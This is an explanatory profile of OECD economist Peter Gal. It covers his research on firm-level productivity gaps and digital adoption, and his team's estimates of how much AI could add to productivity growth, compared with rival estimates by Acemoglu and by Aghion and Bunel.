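# Peter Gal: the OECD productivity economist and his work on artificial intelligence

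## Who is Peter Gal, and what does he do at the OECD?

Peter Gal is a senior economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. He is deputy head of the Structural Policy Research Division in its Economics Department. He studies productivity, which is how much firms and countries produce from the labour and capital they use. He spent most of the 2010s studying why some firms are so much more productive than others. Since 2024, he and his colleagues have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence could add to productivity over ten years.

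Gal's papers estimate AI's effect on labour productivity growth country by country, which is useful to finance ministries. The University of Oxford's *Miracle or Myth?*, the notice for a seminar he gave in Oxford, reports his central result that AI adds about 0.6 percentage points to that growth on average, ranging from 0.1 to 0.95 across OECD countries. Gal was already known for earlier work when he began studying AI. *Details about Peter N. Gal*, a page on the economics research index EconPapers, lists 211 citations for a 2015 study of the world's most productive firms and 206 for its 2016 successor. His AI papers are too recent for citation counts to mean much.

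### Productivity in numbers

If ten people in a workshop make 1,000 chairs a year, its labour productivity, or output per worker, is 100 chairs a year. Suppose the owner installs 30% more machinery and reorganises the work, and the same ten people now make 1,200 chairs a year. Labour productivity has risen by 20%.

Part of that gain comes from the extra machines and part from using everything better. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital together, isolates the second part. A common way to compute it is to divide output by a weighted combination of the two inputs:

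TFP = output / (capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3))

The weights are each input's share of costs, here a third for capital and two thirds for labour. With 30% more capital and the same labour, the combined input rose by about 9%. Output rose by 20%, so TFP rose by a factor of 1.20/1.09, or about 10%. Roughly half of the workshop's gain therefore comes from more equipment and half from better use of what it has. The same split applies to AI, since a firm that buys servers and software is adding capital as well as changing how it works.

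Changes in a growth rate are measured in percentage points. Suppose the workshop's labour productivity growth rises from 1% to 1.6% a year. That is an increase of 0.6 percentage points, although the growth rate is 60% higher. After ten years at the new rate, each worker makes 17% more chairs than at the start, compared with 10% more at the old rate.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, can change a country's average productivity because it spreads through most of the economy. The effect depends heavily on how quickly the technology spreads. In the central scenario of Gal's Oxford talk, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did.

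### The OECD and its working papers

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. It collects statistics, compares national policies and advises governments on them. In its Economics Department, one branch runs the Economic Surveys, which are reports on single countries that other member governments review. Another branch works on forecasts, public finance and "structural" policy, meaning the rules and institutions that shape an economy over the long run. The OECD's *Market Dynamics, Competition and the Role of Industrial Policy* (2020), a conference booklet, describes both branches in its biographies of their directors. Gal's division covers productivity, investment, AI, demographics and climate adaptation, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's *Filiz Unsal*, a profile of a former head of the division.

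Most of Gal's research has been published as OECD working papers. Their authors are named and responsible for the content, and the opinions in them are not the official views of the OECD or its member governments. When a newspaper reports that "the OECD" expects AI to raise growth by a certain amount, the estimate usually comes from a few economists on the OECD's staff.

The standing of OECD papers also varies by series. Staff or outside consultants write the science directorate's working papers to share early findings and get comments. Criscuolo, Gal and Menon's *DynEmp* (2014) belongs to that series. An OECD committee must declassify the same directorate's policy papers before publication. These include *The Dynamics of Employment Growth* (2014), by the same three economists. Declassification is a form of official clearance, but it does not make their estimates an OECD forecast.

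### From Budapest to Amsterdam

Gal earned an MSc in economics at Corvinus University of Budapest and worked at the Central Bank of Hungary. The earliest publication listed under "Peter N. Gal" in RePEc, a public database of economics papers, is a June 2007 article on whether poor investment figures were a risk to growth, published in the central bank's bulletin.

He did his MPhil and PhD through the Tinbergen Institute, a joint graduate school of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam and Erasmus University Rotterdam. He also spent time in the research department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Peter N. Gal*, a profile on the staff-listing website The Org, gives his role there as visiting scholar.

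The same profile lists the Bank of England among his past employers, but his biography for the Oxford seminar mentions the IMF and the Hungarian central bank and not the Bank of England. The Bank published Gal and Pinter's *Capital over the business cycle* (2013) as a working paper, but the title page lists a Bank affiliation only for Gabor Pinter. Gal's affiliations there are the Tinbergen Institute, VU University Amsterdam and the OECD. He may have worked at the Bank at some point, but a profile on an aggregator is not enough to establish it.

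### A thesis about frictions

Gal received his doctorate from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam on 6 July 2017, six years after he joined the OECD. Eric Bartelsman supervised his thesis, *Essays on the role of frictions for firms, sectors and the macroeconomy* (2017), with Sabien Dobbelaere as co-supervisor. Bartelsman, a professor of economics at the university since 2000, had worked in the 1990s on making firm data comparable across countries, the kind of data that Gal's OECD studies depend on.

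In economics, a friction is anything that stops a firm from adjusting freely to market conditions, such as a bank's refusal to lend or a law that makes dismissals expensive. Frictions keep workers and capital from moving at once to wherever they produce most, as they would in a textbook economy, so weak firms can survive next to strong ones for years. Gal applied this idea in two pieces of research from his doctoral years, which may or may not have become chapters of his thesis.

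One is his paper with Pinter on whether it matters if firms own or rent their machines and buildings. It would not matter in a market without frictions, but it does when borrowing is limited. An owner who leases out a machine can get it back from a bankrupt customer more easily than a lender can seize collateral, so owners will rent to firms that banks turn away. Using the accounts of listed US companies from 1980 to 2011, Gal and Pinter calculated rent as a share of each firm's total capital costs, including depreciation and interest on the capital it owned. The share averaged 37% among the smallest quarter of firms and 16% among the largest.

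They also found that firms rent more in recessions. In their model, this happens because a crisis lowers interest rates. Rental fees fall by the full amount, but the cost of owning falls only in proportion to the share of the purchase financed with credit, so renting becomes relatively cheap. Savers also gain, because they can buy equipment to rent out with money they cannot lend to firms short of credit. This keeps interest rates from falling as far and speeds up the recovery. Countries with larger rental sectors did lose less output after financial crises. This is the weakest evidence, since countries with well-developed leasing markets probably differ in other ways too, but the company data and the model support the same conclusion.

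The other project dealt with jobs. Unemployment rose far more in some countries than in others during the 2008–09 recession, and the depth of the recession was only part of the reason. *The role of institutions and firm heterogeneity for labor market adjustment* (2012), a set of conference slides by Gal, Hijzen and Wolf, reports a correlation of 0.60 between a country's fall in GDP and its rise in unemployment. Without Spain, Estonia and Ireland, the correlation drops to 0.38, so the fall in output accounts for only about a seventh of the variation among the remaining countries.

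In their draft paper, *The Role of Institutions and Firm Heterogeneity for Labor Market Resilience* (2012), the three economists cautioned against attributing the rest to labour law, because firms differ in how easily they can adjust. Two countries with identical laws could therefore see different job losses if the recession hit different kinds of firm, or if one country has more of the vulnerable kind. Data on individual firms can begin to separate these explanations, which national averages cannot do. Much of Gal's later work also builds from firm-level evidence to a national figure.

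### Posts at the OECD since 2011

Gal joined the OECD in June 2011, according to The Org. He seems to have worked first in the employment directorate. His draft with Alexander Hijzen and Zoltan Wolf lists the OECD's Employment Analysis and Policy Division under the authors' names, and the slides list the Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs. By 2013 he was publishing in the Economics Department's series, beginning with a paper on how to measure firms' total factor productivity using ORBIS, a commercial database of company accounts.

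In the same period he worked on DynEmp, a project that studied which firms create and destroy jobs. National business registers contain the necessary data, but they are confidential. As Criscuolo, Gal and Menon (2013) explained in a presentation of the project, each country therefore ran the same program on its own register and sent back only aggregate results that did not identify any firm. Seventeen countries had joined by the end of 2013.

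The public record does not show whether Gal held a post in the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation or only wrote with its staff. DynEmp papers appeared in the directorate's series, but its working papers can come from outside consultants as well as staff, so a byline there is weak evidence that he held a post. Gal's biographies mention only the Economics Department.

In the Economics Department, Gal co-wrote several papers on the United Kingdom in 2017 and 2018, mostly about why some British regions are so much less productive than others. He also contributed to the OECD's 2017 survey of the British economy. With his colleague Balázs Égert, he developed a method for estimating how much a reform, such as looser regulation of product markets, would add to a country's income.

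He later managed the Global Forum on Productivity, a network that the OECD runs for officials and researchers who work on productivity policy. The World Economic Forum's *Peter Gal*, an undated profile, describes him as the Global Forum's project manager. The Org connects that job with research on "the human side of productivity", whose main paper came out in 2021, so he probably held it around then. The Global Forum's audience seems to include the people who would have to act on research like Gal's. The OECD's *2016 Conference of the Global Forum on Productivity* (2016), a who's who for a meeting in Lisbon, lists speakers from finance and economy ministries in Portugal, Italy and Mexico, from several central banks and from New Zealand's Productivity Commission.

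For the past few years, Gal has led a team of economists at the OECD who study how AI affects productivity in the economy as a whole.

### The people he writes with

Gal rarely publishes alone, and his co-authors fall roughly into an earlier group that worked on firms and a later one that works on AI.

Chiara Criscuolo was a senior economist in the science directorate, where she coordinated large cross-country projects on firm data. She and Gal wrote the DynEmp papers with Carlo Menon, and later studied how workers' skills, the diversity of managers and staff, and teleworking relate to firms' productivity.

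Dan Andrews joined the OECD in 2009 after a decade at the Reserve Bank of Australia and was leading the Economics Department's productivity work by 2016. He, Gal and Criscuolo wrote two studies of frontier firms, the most productive firms in each industry, and these remain Gal's most cited papers. Andrews then moved to the Australian Treasury, where he co-chaired the Global Forum on Productivity. He later helped found the e61 Institute, an Australian think tank, and has since returned to the OECD, according to his ERSA speaker biography, *Dan Andrews*.

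Giuseppe Nicoletti worked with Gal in both periods, on the 2019 studies of digital technology in European firms, the 2021 papers on skills and telework, and the first of the AI papers, an April 2024 survey of how AI might affect productivity and of the early evidence.

Francesco Filippucci, an OECD economist, was the lead author of that survey and has co-written each of the team's estimates since. Matthias Schief joined the OECD in 2023 with a PhD from Brown University and works on population ageing as well as AI, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's *Matthias Schief*. In 2024 he wrote about productivity in ageing societies with Gal and Christophe André. That November, Schief, Gal and Filippucci published the first full estimate of AI's effect. Katharina Laengle, also at the OECD, joined them for the 2025 paper on the G7 economies, and Muhammed Yildirim of Harvard's Growth Lab joined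 the four for the 2026 paper on trade.

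## What did his research on firms and digital technology find?

In the 2010s, Gal and his co-authors found that the most productive firms were pulling away from the rest, and that digital technology may have widened the gap. Most of this work uses ORBIS, a commercial database of company accounts, so its reliability depends on how well accounts measure productivity.

### Measuring productivity from company accounts

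Gal (2013), in *Measuring Total Factor Productivity at the Firm Level using OECD-ORBIS*, explained how to compute TFP from a firm's accounts. He measured output as value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays for materials and services. The weights for capital and labour can come from their shares of value added in the industry, but Gal also estimated them statistically. This is difficult because a firm that becomes more productive usually hires more people, so an ordinary regression overstates how much the new staff contributed to output. One remedy, a technique by the econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge, uses a firm's purchases of materials as a sign of productivity changes that the accounts do not record.

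The bigger obstacle was missing data. For 1999–2009, ORBIS had about 42 million yearly records from OECD countries with both sales and employment, but only a quarter of them, and only eight of the 19 million US records, contained everything needed to calculate TFP.

Gal filled many of the gaps by calculating value added as wages plus profits. Where firms did not report wages, he multiplied their number of employees by the industry's average wage, adjusted for the firm's size, age and profit per employee. He checked the results in five European countries where he also had the real figures. The correlation between real and reconstructed TFP was about 0.8 to 0.9 for levels and 0.6 to 0.7 for growth. The reconstruction also understated the differences between firms. On one measure, a firm at the 90th percentile of its industry was 3.7 times as productive as one at the 10th percentile in the real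 data, but only 2.7 times as productive in the reconstructed data.

Small and young firms are also scarce in ORBIS. Gal corrected for size by counting small firms in the database more than once, until employment in each industry and size class matched official totals. In 2005 the average Swedish firm was counted 1.2 times and the average Portuguese firm about 148 times. This works only if the small firms in the database resemble those outside it, which is doubtful when each one represents so many others.

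ORBIS has no data on hours worked, workers' skills or the prices that firms charge. A firm therefore looks more efficient if its staff work longer hours or have better training, or if it simply charges more. A US International Trade Commission paper, *Using Firm-Level Data to Compare Productivities Across Countries and Sectors*, nevertheless follows Gal's approach.

The DynEmp project used official business registers, which are a better source on young firms. In *The Dynamics of Employment Growth*, Criscuolo, Gal and Menon found that young firms created jobs on balance in 17 OECD countries and Brazil, while older small and medium-sized firms tended to shed them. Young firms remained net job creators even during the financial crisis, although the crisis hit their entry and early growth hardest.

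### A widening gap between firms

Productivity growth slowed in many OECD countries even before the 2008 financial crisis. Pessimists such as Robert Gordon doubted that new technology could still raise productivity as much as it had in the past, while optimists such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee expected large gains from digital technology. Both sides relied mostly on national statistics, but Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Gal looked at individual firms. If innovation was slowing, productivity growth at the leading firms should have slowed too.

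Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal published *The Best versus the Rest* in 2016 and a revised version in 2019. For the revised version, they used ORBIS company accounts from 24 OECD countries for 1997 to 2014, leaving out farming, finance and firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer. They pooled the countries, ranked the firms in each industry by productivity every year and called the top 5% the global frontier. A typical industry had about 80 frontier firms, while retail and construction each had 400 to 500. The frontier included Google, Samsung and BMW. On average, frontier firms were three to four times as productive as the rest.

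The most productive firms, those at the frontier, had not slowed down. Between 2001 and 2013, their labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year in manufacturing, compared with 0.6% for all other firms. In services, it grew by 3.6% a year, compared with 0.4% for the others. Over twelve years, that is a rise of about 54% for frontier service firms and 5% for the rest.

The authors redrew the frontier every year, so these figures do not follow a fixed group of companies. The 54% compares the best service firms of 2013 with the best of 2001, and many firms are in only one of the two groups.

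Heavier investment in equipment explains little of the gap, since TFP diverged about as much as labour productivity. But TFP here is a broad category that includes good management and know-how, as well as spending on brands, training and organisation that company accounts do not treat as capital.

The main objection is that the frontier firms may have become better at charging high prices rather than at producing. Andrews and colleagues estimated each firm's mark-up, how far its price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, and subtracted it from measured TFP. The gap widened by a similar amount when they ranked the firms again on the corrected measure. With the original ranking, rising mark-ups accounted for about a third of the widening in services before the crisis, and most of that effect disappeared afterwards. These results answer much of the objection, but the correction is an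 estimate based on company accounts that don't include prices.

Uneven coverage in the database could also distort the result. ORBIS covers Europe far better than the United States, where it contains mainly listed companies, and its coverage changes over time. The authors compared their firms with industry totals from national accounts. Industry-wide productivity grew more slowly than productivity at the frontier and faster than in other firms, as it should if the sample is sound. The productivity gap also appeared when they used the top 100 firms or the top 10%, when they defined industries more narrowly, and when they dropped subsidiaries, which can shift profits within a corporate group.

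Official data provide more persuasive support. In his lecture slides *Laggards or Leaders?*, Gal (2019) presented results from MultiProd, an OECD project that uses national production surveys and business registers. Within countries too, the productivity ratio between strong and weak firms in the same industry had risen. But the gap had widened more between weak and typical firms than between typical and strong ones, which a comparison of the top 5% with everyone else cannot show. This pattern suggests that struggling firms were at least as much of a problem as leaders pulling ahead.

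### Why the others fell behind

Digital markets favour a few winners because an online service can add customers at almost no extra cost and often becomes more useful as more people join. Andrews and colleagues found patterns that fit this. The gap widened about 1 percentage point a year faster in services than in manufacturing, and another 3 points faster in data services, the industry that includes Google. In that industry, the top 2% of firms pulled away even from the rest of the top 5%. Frontier firms also gained market share without adding staff any faster than other firms.

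But the gap also grew in ordinary services, so Gal and his co-authors tested whether good methods were spreading more slowly. A firm far behind the frontier has more to copy, so it should grow faster than one close to it. This catch-up effect weakened by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–14, and most of the decline came before the financial crisis. Newcomers also found it harder to reach the top. In services, the share of frontier firms that had already been at the frontier shortly before rose from 48% in 2001–03 to 55% in 2011–13.

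Competition seems to have weakened too. The share of young firms fell, while more old firms survived despite repeated losses. Andrews and colleagues did not try to measure how much each cause contributed, and the causes probably reinforce one another, since a firm under little pressure from rivals has less reason to copy the leaders.

The authors found that productivity grew more slowly in industries where the gap widened faster, even though a wider gap need not be bad for a country and could simply mean that the best firms are improving quickly. At the average pace of divergence, the difference came to 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. This result describes the slowdown better than it explains it, because when most firms stagnate, for whatever reason, the gap widens and the industry's growth falls at the same time.

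Andrews and colleagues also examined whether government policy had widened the gap. They used an OECD index of how far regulation restricts competition, for example through limits on who may enter a profession or rules on shop opening hours. Across ten service industries in 14 countries between 1998 and 2013, the gap grew more where governments had loosened the rules less. In legal and accounting services it grew by 3.8% a year, and they estimated that 1.7 percentage points of this might have been avoided if reform had been as fast as in telecommunications, the most extensively reformed industry.

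The causation could run the other way, because weak firms have good reason to lobby for protection. Gal and his co-authors therefore looked only at reform that seemed to come from outside pressure, such as a wave of deregulation in other countries. The estimated effect became larger but less precise. Gal's slides include four estimates that also correct for mark-ups, of which three are statistically indistinguishable from zero and the fourth is borderline. The evidence that slow reform widened the gap is therefore weaker than the evidence that the gap exists.

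### What digital tools did for productivity

If technology was spreading too slowly, the next question was how much firms gain when it does spread. Earlier research had given mixed answers. In one sceptical paper, Gal's thesis supervisor Eric Bartelsman and two colleagues found that broadband had no significant effect on productivity within firms, although it had a positive effect overall.

Company accounts do not show which software a firm uses. *Digitalisation and Productivity* (Gal, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2019) therefore combined ORBIS with surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, on the share of firms in each industry and country that use a given technology. A Spanish hotel, for example, would get the adoption rate of its industry in Spain, whether or not it used the technology itself. The data covered firms with at least ten employees in 19 EU countries and Turkey from 2010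 to 2015, with a total of about 1.5 million yearly observations.

They studied five technologies:

- high-speed broadband
- customer relationship software, which keeps track of a firm's dealings with its customers
- enterprise resource planning, which joins functions such as purchasing, stock and accounting in one system
- cloud computing
- more complex cloud services, such as renting computing power

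For each technology, they estimated how a firm's TFP growth varied with adoption in its industry, controlling for the firm's size, age and distance from the frontier. The table shows the extra annual TFP growth, in percentage points, associated with an adoption rate 10 percentage points higher.

| Technology | Average firm | Least productive quarter | Most productive quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed broadband | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
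| Customer relationship software | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Enterprise resource planning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Cloud computing | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Complex cloud services | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The estimates for complex cloud services are too imprecise to be evidence of any effect. For the other technologies, the estimated gains accumulate over time. If the estimates are causal, a 10-percentage-point increase in broadband adoption would raise the average firm's TFP by 5.8% after five years, and the same increase in cloud computing would raise it by 3.5%.

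The firms that were already productive gained most, except with cloud computing. Gal and colleagues suggested that productive firms may be more likely to adopt the technology, may have the managers and skilled staff to use it well, and may deal more often with other digital firms. The data cannot separate these explanations, but the results on skills support the second. The gain from broadband was more than a quarter smaller where skilled workers were scarce than where they were plentiful. Resource planning software may be the clearest case, since a firm has to reorganise much of its work around it. Cloud computing requires less because a firm can rent capacity instead of building its own data centre, which may be why less productive firms did comparatively well with it.

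Gains were also larger in industries with a lot of routine work, and for most of the technologies they were larger in manufacturing than in services. This limits the gains to a whole economy, because services make up most of the output of rich countries.

None of this proves that the technology caused the growth. Using industry averages reduces the risk that growth led to adoption, because one firm's success has little influence on how many of its competitors buy cloud services. But good management may lead an industry both to adopt more software and to grow faster. For most technologies, Eurostat had data for only a year or two, so Gal and colleagues used one average adoption rate for the whole period and could not see whether productivity changed after adoption rose. Only resource planning software had enough years of data to test whether earlier adoption was associated with later growth,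 and it was. The results also held when they accounted for regulation and skill shortages.

The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. TFP in the sample grew by only about 1% a year on average, so an extra 1.4 points from a modest rise in broadband use seems too large to come from broadband alone. Some of it probably reflects the reorganisation that came with the technology, as the authors acknowledged, and some may reflect differences between industries that they could not measure. But their method leaves out any gains from productive firms growing at the expense of weak ones, which would make the estimates too low.

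Later work for the European Central Bank reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. In *Digitalisation and productivity*, Bunel, Bijnens and colleagues found that digital adoption could raise firms' productivity in the medium term, but that many firms and sectors saw no significant gain.

### Platforms, telework and skills

Technology can also affect a firm's productivity by changing the market it sells in. In *Like It or Not?* (2019), Gal and three colleagues studied how online platforms affected existing hotels, restaurants, taxi firms and shops in ten OECD countries, using Google search data to estimate each platform's popularity. Platforms that connect customers with existing businesses, such as hotel booking sites, were associated with higher productivity in those businesses, perhaps because reviews and ratings made them compete harder. Platforms that bring in new kinds of competitors,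 such as home-sharing and ride-hailing services, had no clear effect on average. The gains were smaller where one platform had dominated its market for a long time.

The pandemic suddenly changed how people used technology they already had. In 2021 Criscuolo, Gal and three co-authors reported on an online survey of managers and workers in 25 countries about working from home. Both groups thought it had been good for their firms' performance and for workers' well-being, and wanted more of it than before the pandemic. They put the ideal at two or three days a week, which saves commuting time but still leaves days for colleagues to meet and learn from one another. The survey collected opinions and did not measure output. People who like working from home have a reason to believe it makes them productive, and respondents were comparing an emergency with their memories of normal work.

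*The Human Side of Productivity* (2021), by Criscuolo, Gal, Leidecker and Nicoletti, examined who works in the most productive firms, which ORBIS does not show. It used records from ten countries that link firms to their individual employees. Differences in the skills and diversity of staff and managers accounted for about a third of the productivity gap between the top 10% of firms and those in the middle. Managers' skills were especially important, partly because skilled managers got more out of skilled workers. Even the best firms employed many people with low or medium skills. The one-third figure does not establish cause, because productive firms can afford better staff and some of the difference in skills may be a result of their success.

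This research gave Gal reason to expect a new technology to help some firms long before its effects appeared in national productivity figures. Buying software is often easier than putting it to use, which requires people with the right skills and managers willing to reorganise the work. The disruption can also lower output at first. Gal and his co-authors therefore advised governments to combine support for digital adoption with easier access to skills for firms that had fallen behind.

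## How do Gal and his co-authors estimate AI's effect on productivity?

Gal and his co-authors start from experiments on how much more people get done with AI. They scale that gain down because AI helps with only some tasks and only some firms will use it. They then put the results for each industry into a model of the whole economy. In 2024 they estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over the next decade. A 2026 version raised the upper end to 0.9.

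### The April 2024 review

The work began as a survey of a field with little agreement. *Artificial intelligence promises and perils for productivity and broad based economic growth* (2024), an OECD blog post about the survey, contrasts optimists, who expected AI to add 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, with the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected about 0.1.

In their 2024 survey, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, Francesco Filippucci, Gal, Cecilia Jona-Lasinio, Alvaro Leandro and Giuseppe Nicoletti treated AI as a production technology. It uses software, skills, data and computing power to produce predictions, recommendations and text, or physical work if it runs a robot. They thought AI might differ from earlier general-purpose technologies because some systems can work with little supervision, improve themselves and speed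 up research. Faster research matters most in the long run, since it could keep productivity growing after every firm has adopted AI.

In the experiments Gal and his co-authors collected, productivity gains from AI ranged from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. But they doubted that such gains would automatically add up to national growth. The leading firms might keep the benefits to themselves, as Gal had seen with earlier digital tools, and workers might end up in industries where productivity hardly grows.

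### From tasks to industries

In November 2024, Filippucci, Gal and Matthias Schief put numbers on these questions in *Miracle or Myth?*, the working paper behind Gal's Oxford talk. They adapted a formula of Acemoglu's to single industries:

TFP gain over ten years = task-level gain × AI exposure × AI adoption

They set the task-level gain at 30%. *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief), which accompanies the 2026 version, lists seven studies behind this figure. The subjects included call-centre staff (mostly in the Philippines), freelance programmers, management consultants and members of the British public writing emails. The average gain was 37%, or 31% without the three coding studies, whose estimates tend to be large and imprecise.

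Some of these percentages measure extra output and others measure time saved. The call-centre staff handled 15% more enquiries per hour, while the freelance programmers needed 56% less time, so they could do 126% more in an hour. When Gal and his co-authors converted every study to output per hour, the average rose above 50%, or to 41% without coding. They still kept 30% and called it "relatively conservative", partly because the tasks in an experiment may suit AI unusually well. Using 41% instead would raise all their estimates by more than a third.

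Gal and his co-authors measured AI exposure using ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people judge the tasks in a US government database of occupations. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) explains the two versions they use. In the baseline version, a task counts as exposed if a 2023 language model could make it at least 50% faster. The expanded version adds tasks that the model could speed up that much only with extra software built on top of it. In the baseline, about half of the tasks in IT services and finance are exposed, compared with 10% to 20% in construction.

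AI adoption is the hardest of the three to estimate because it lies in the future. Gal and his co-authors looked at how many US firms used earlier technologies ten years after an easy-to-use version, such as the IBM PC, appeared. The share was 23% for electricity and 40% for computers and the internet. They counted only firms that use AI regularly in their core business as adopters. In 2024, about 4% of US firms did so, while 9% used AI for any purpose.

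With half of all tasks exposed and 40% of firms using AI, the formula gives:

30% × 50% × 40% = 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year

The 50% is a round figure, calculated backwards from Gal and his co-authors' result for the United States. It is consistent with their later finding that expanded exposure ranges from just over 30% to 60% across OECD and G20 countries. The same calculation for their low estimate, with 23% adoption, implies baseline exposure of about 36%.

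Gal and his co-authors multiply the TFP gain by 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity. When firms become more efficient, investment becomes more profitable, so they buy more equipment, which further raises each worker's output. If capital has a weight of one third, as in the workshop example, and eventually grows as fast as output, labour productivity grows by the TFP gain divided by two thirds. A TFP gain of 0.6 points therefore becomes a labour productivity gain of 0.9 points. The authors call this step simplistic. It describes the long run, and firms may not finish investing within ten years.

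### From industries to the whole economy

Adding up the direct gains in each industry, weighted by size, would give a first estimate. But industries also buy from one another and compete for workers, so Gal and his co-authors used a general equilibrium model, in which prices, wages and production adjust together. The model adds two effects to the direct gains. The first increases them, because industries benefit when AI lowers the price of what they buy. If AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, a builder who pays an accountant has lower costs too. The second is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. It slows growth when industries with slow productivity growth take a larger share of the economy.

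Suppose an economy has 50 financial advisers and 50 carers. Each produces one unit, and customers insist on equal amounts of advice and care. AI then doubles each adviser's output but leaves each carer's unchanged. If workers can change jobs, 33 will give advice and 67 will provide care, producing about 67 units of each instead of 50. Total output rises by 33%, although half the economy became twice as productive.

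The size of the effect depends on how willing customers are to switch. In a simplified model in the appendix, where workers move freely, the spending on one industry relative to another is proportional to

(productivity of the first / productivity of the second)^(σ − 1)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly customers shift towards products that become cheaper. When σ = 1, they buy just enough more of the cheaper product to keep its share of spending constant. There is then no Baumol effect, and output in the example would rise by 41%. When σ is below 1, the improving industry shrinks as a share of the economy.

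The appendix shows that keeping workers in the fast-growing industry would reduce the gain from AI. If no adviser in the example could become a carer, the economy would still have only 50 units of care, and nobody would want the extra advice. The price of advice would collapse, so the AI gain would be worth nothing.

A milder version of this happened during the computer boom. According to the slides on *Miracle or Myth?*, TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

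### The estimates for the United States

With baseline exposure and 23% adoption, AI adds about 0.25 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. With expanded exposure and 40% adoption, it adds about 0.6 points. The estimates for labour productivity growth range from 0.4 to 0.9 points. In their summary of *Miracle or Myth?*, Gal and his co-authors compare this range with recent labour productivity growth of 1% to 1.5% a year across the OECD, so even the low estimate would be noticeable.

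They also modelled a scenario in which knowledge-intensive industries adopt AI faster than the rest, customers hardly change what they buy and workers cannot move between industries. In another, AI doubles productivity in a few of the most exposed industries and does much less elsewhere, which resembles the computer boom. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's column *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Baumol effect reduces the gain by a third in that case. In a final scenario, AI combined with robots also speeds up manual work. The gains are then larger and spread more evenly, and the Baumol effect disappears.

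The 2026 version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 65 US industries. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate that AI contributes up to 0.9 percentage points to annual total factor productivity (TFP) growth. They found that the Baumol effect stays small if customers switch readily enough between products or if labour and capital can move freely.

The task-level gain is still 30%, so the increase most likely comes from faster adoption. In 2025 the team had added a scenario in which AI spreads like the mobile phone and reaches about 60% of firms in leading countries. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated that this would raise US labour productivity growth by up to 1.3 points. Dividing that by 1.5 gives just under 0.9 points of TFP, as does the formula with 60% adoption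 in place of 40%.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is lower

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) puts the TFP gain at no more than 0.66% over a decade, about a ninth of Gal's higher 2024 estimate. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and got ten times his result. The table compares the inputs of both papers, as set out in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, with those of Gal and his co-authors. Gal's exposure figures are implied by his results.

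| Input | Acemoglu | Gal, low | Gal, high | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | 20% | about 36% | about 50% | 60% |
| AI adoption | 23% | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Task-level gain | 27% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | not applied | not applied | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 2.5% | 6% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu and Gal hardly differ on how much AI helps with a task. They also use the same adoption figure in the low scenario, although Acemoglu's is the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate and Gal's is a share of firms. The gap between their productivity estimates comes about equally from exposure and from labour's share of costs. Acemoglu assumes that AI saves only wages, so he cuts the gain roughly in half. Gal and his co-authors reply that a programmer who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office for other work,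 so the saving applies to capital as well.

Their argument is reasonable for office work over ten years, since a firm can eventually rent less space or fit more work into it. It is weaker where equipment stays in use after a worker finishes early. Acemoglu thinks even his own figure may be too high, because the experiments cover tasks that are easy to learn. AI may help less with tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

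In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) drew on past technological revolutions to estimate that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Their version of the task formula gives a median of 0.68, close to Gal's higher 2024 estimate. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because they chose larger values for exposure, adoption and the task-level gain, but then scaled the result down to labour's share, which Gal does not do.

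Productivity estimates can be low even when exposure to AI is high. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts 40% of US GDP as exposed but projects that TFP will be only 1.5% higher by 2035. In that model, shifts between industries add slightly to growth because productivity already grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI.

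### AI progress since 2023

None of the seven experiments used an AI system from after 2023, and the exposure ratings describe the language models of that year. Critics who expect rapid AI progress object that a ten-year projection should let the task-level gain grow. Gal and his co-authors answered that they meant to study the AI that existed, with a few likely additions such as better software, and that it was too early to say what new kinds of AI would do. They also pointed out that a firm gets little from AI in its core business until it has invested in data and skills and reorganised its work. Gal's earlier research on digital technology supports this point.

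Gal and his co-authors have since moved closer to their critics' view on adoption. Official surveys show that the share of firms using AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025, in both the EU and the United States. If adoption continues along that path, it will reach about 60% in ten years, as in the mobile-phone scenario. Gal and his co-authors still kept 40% as their central case.

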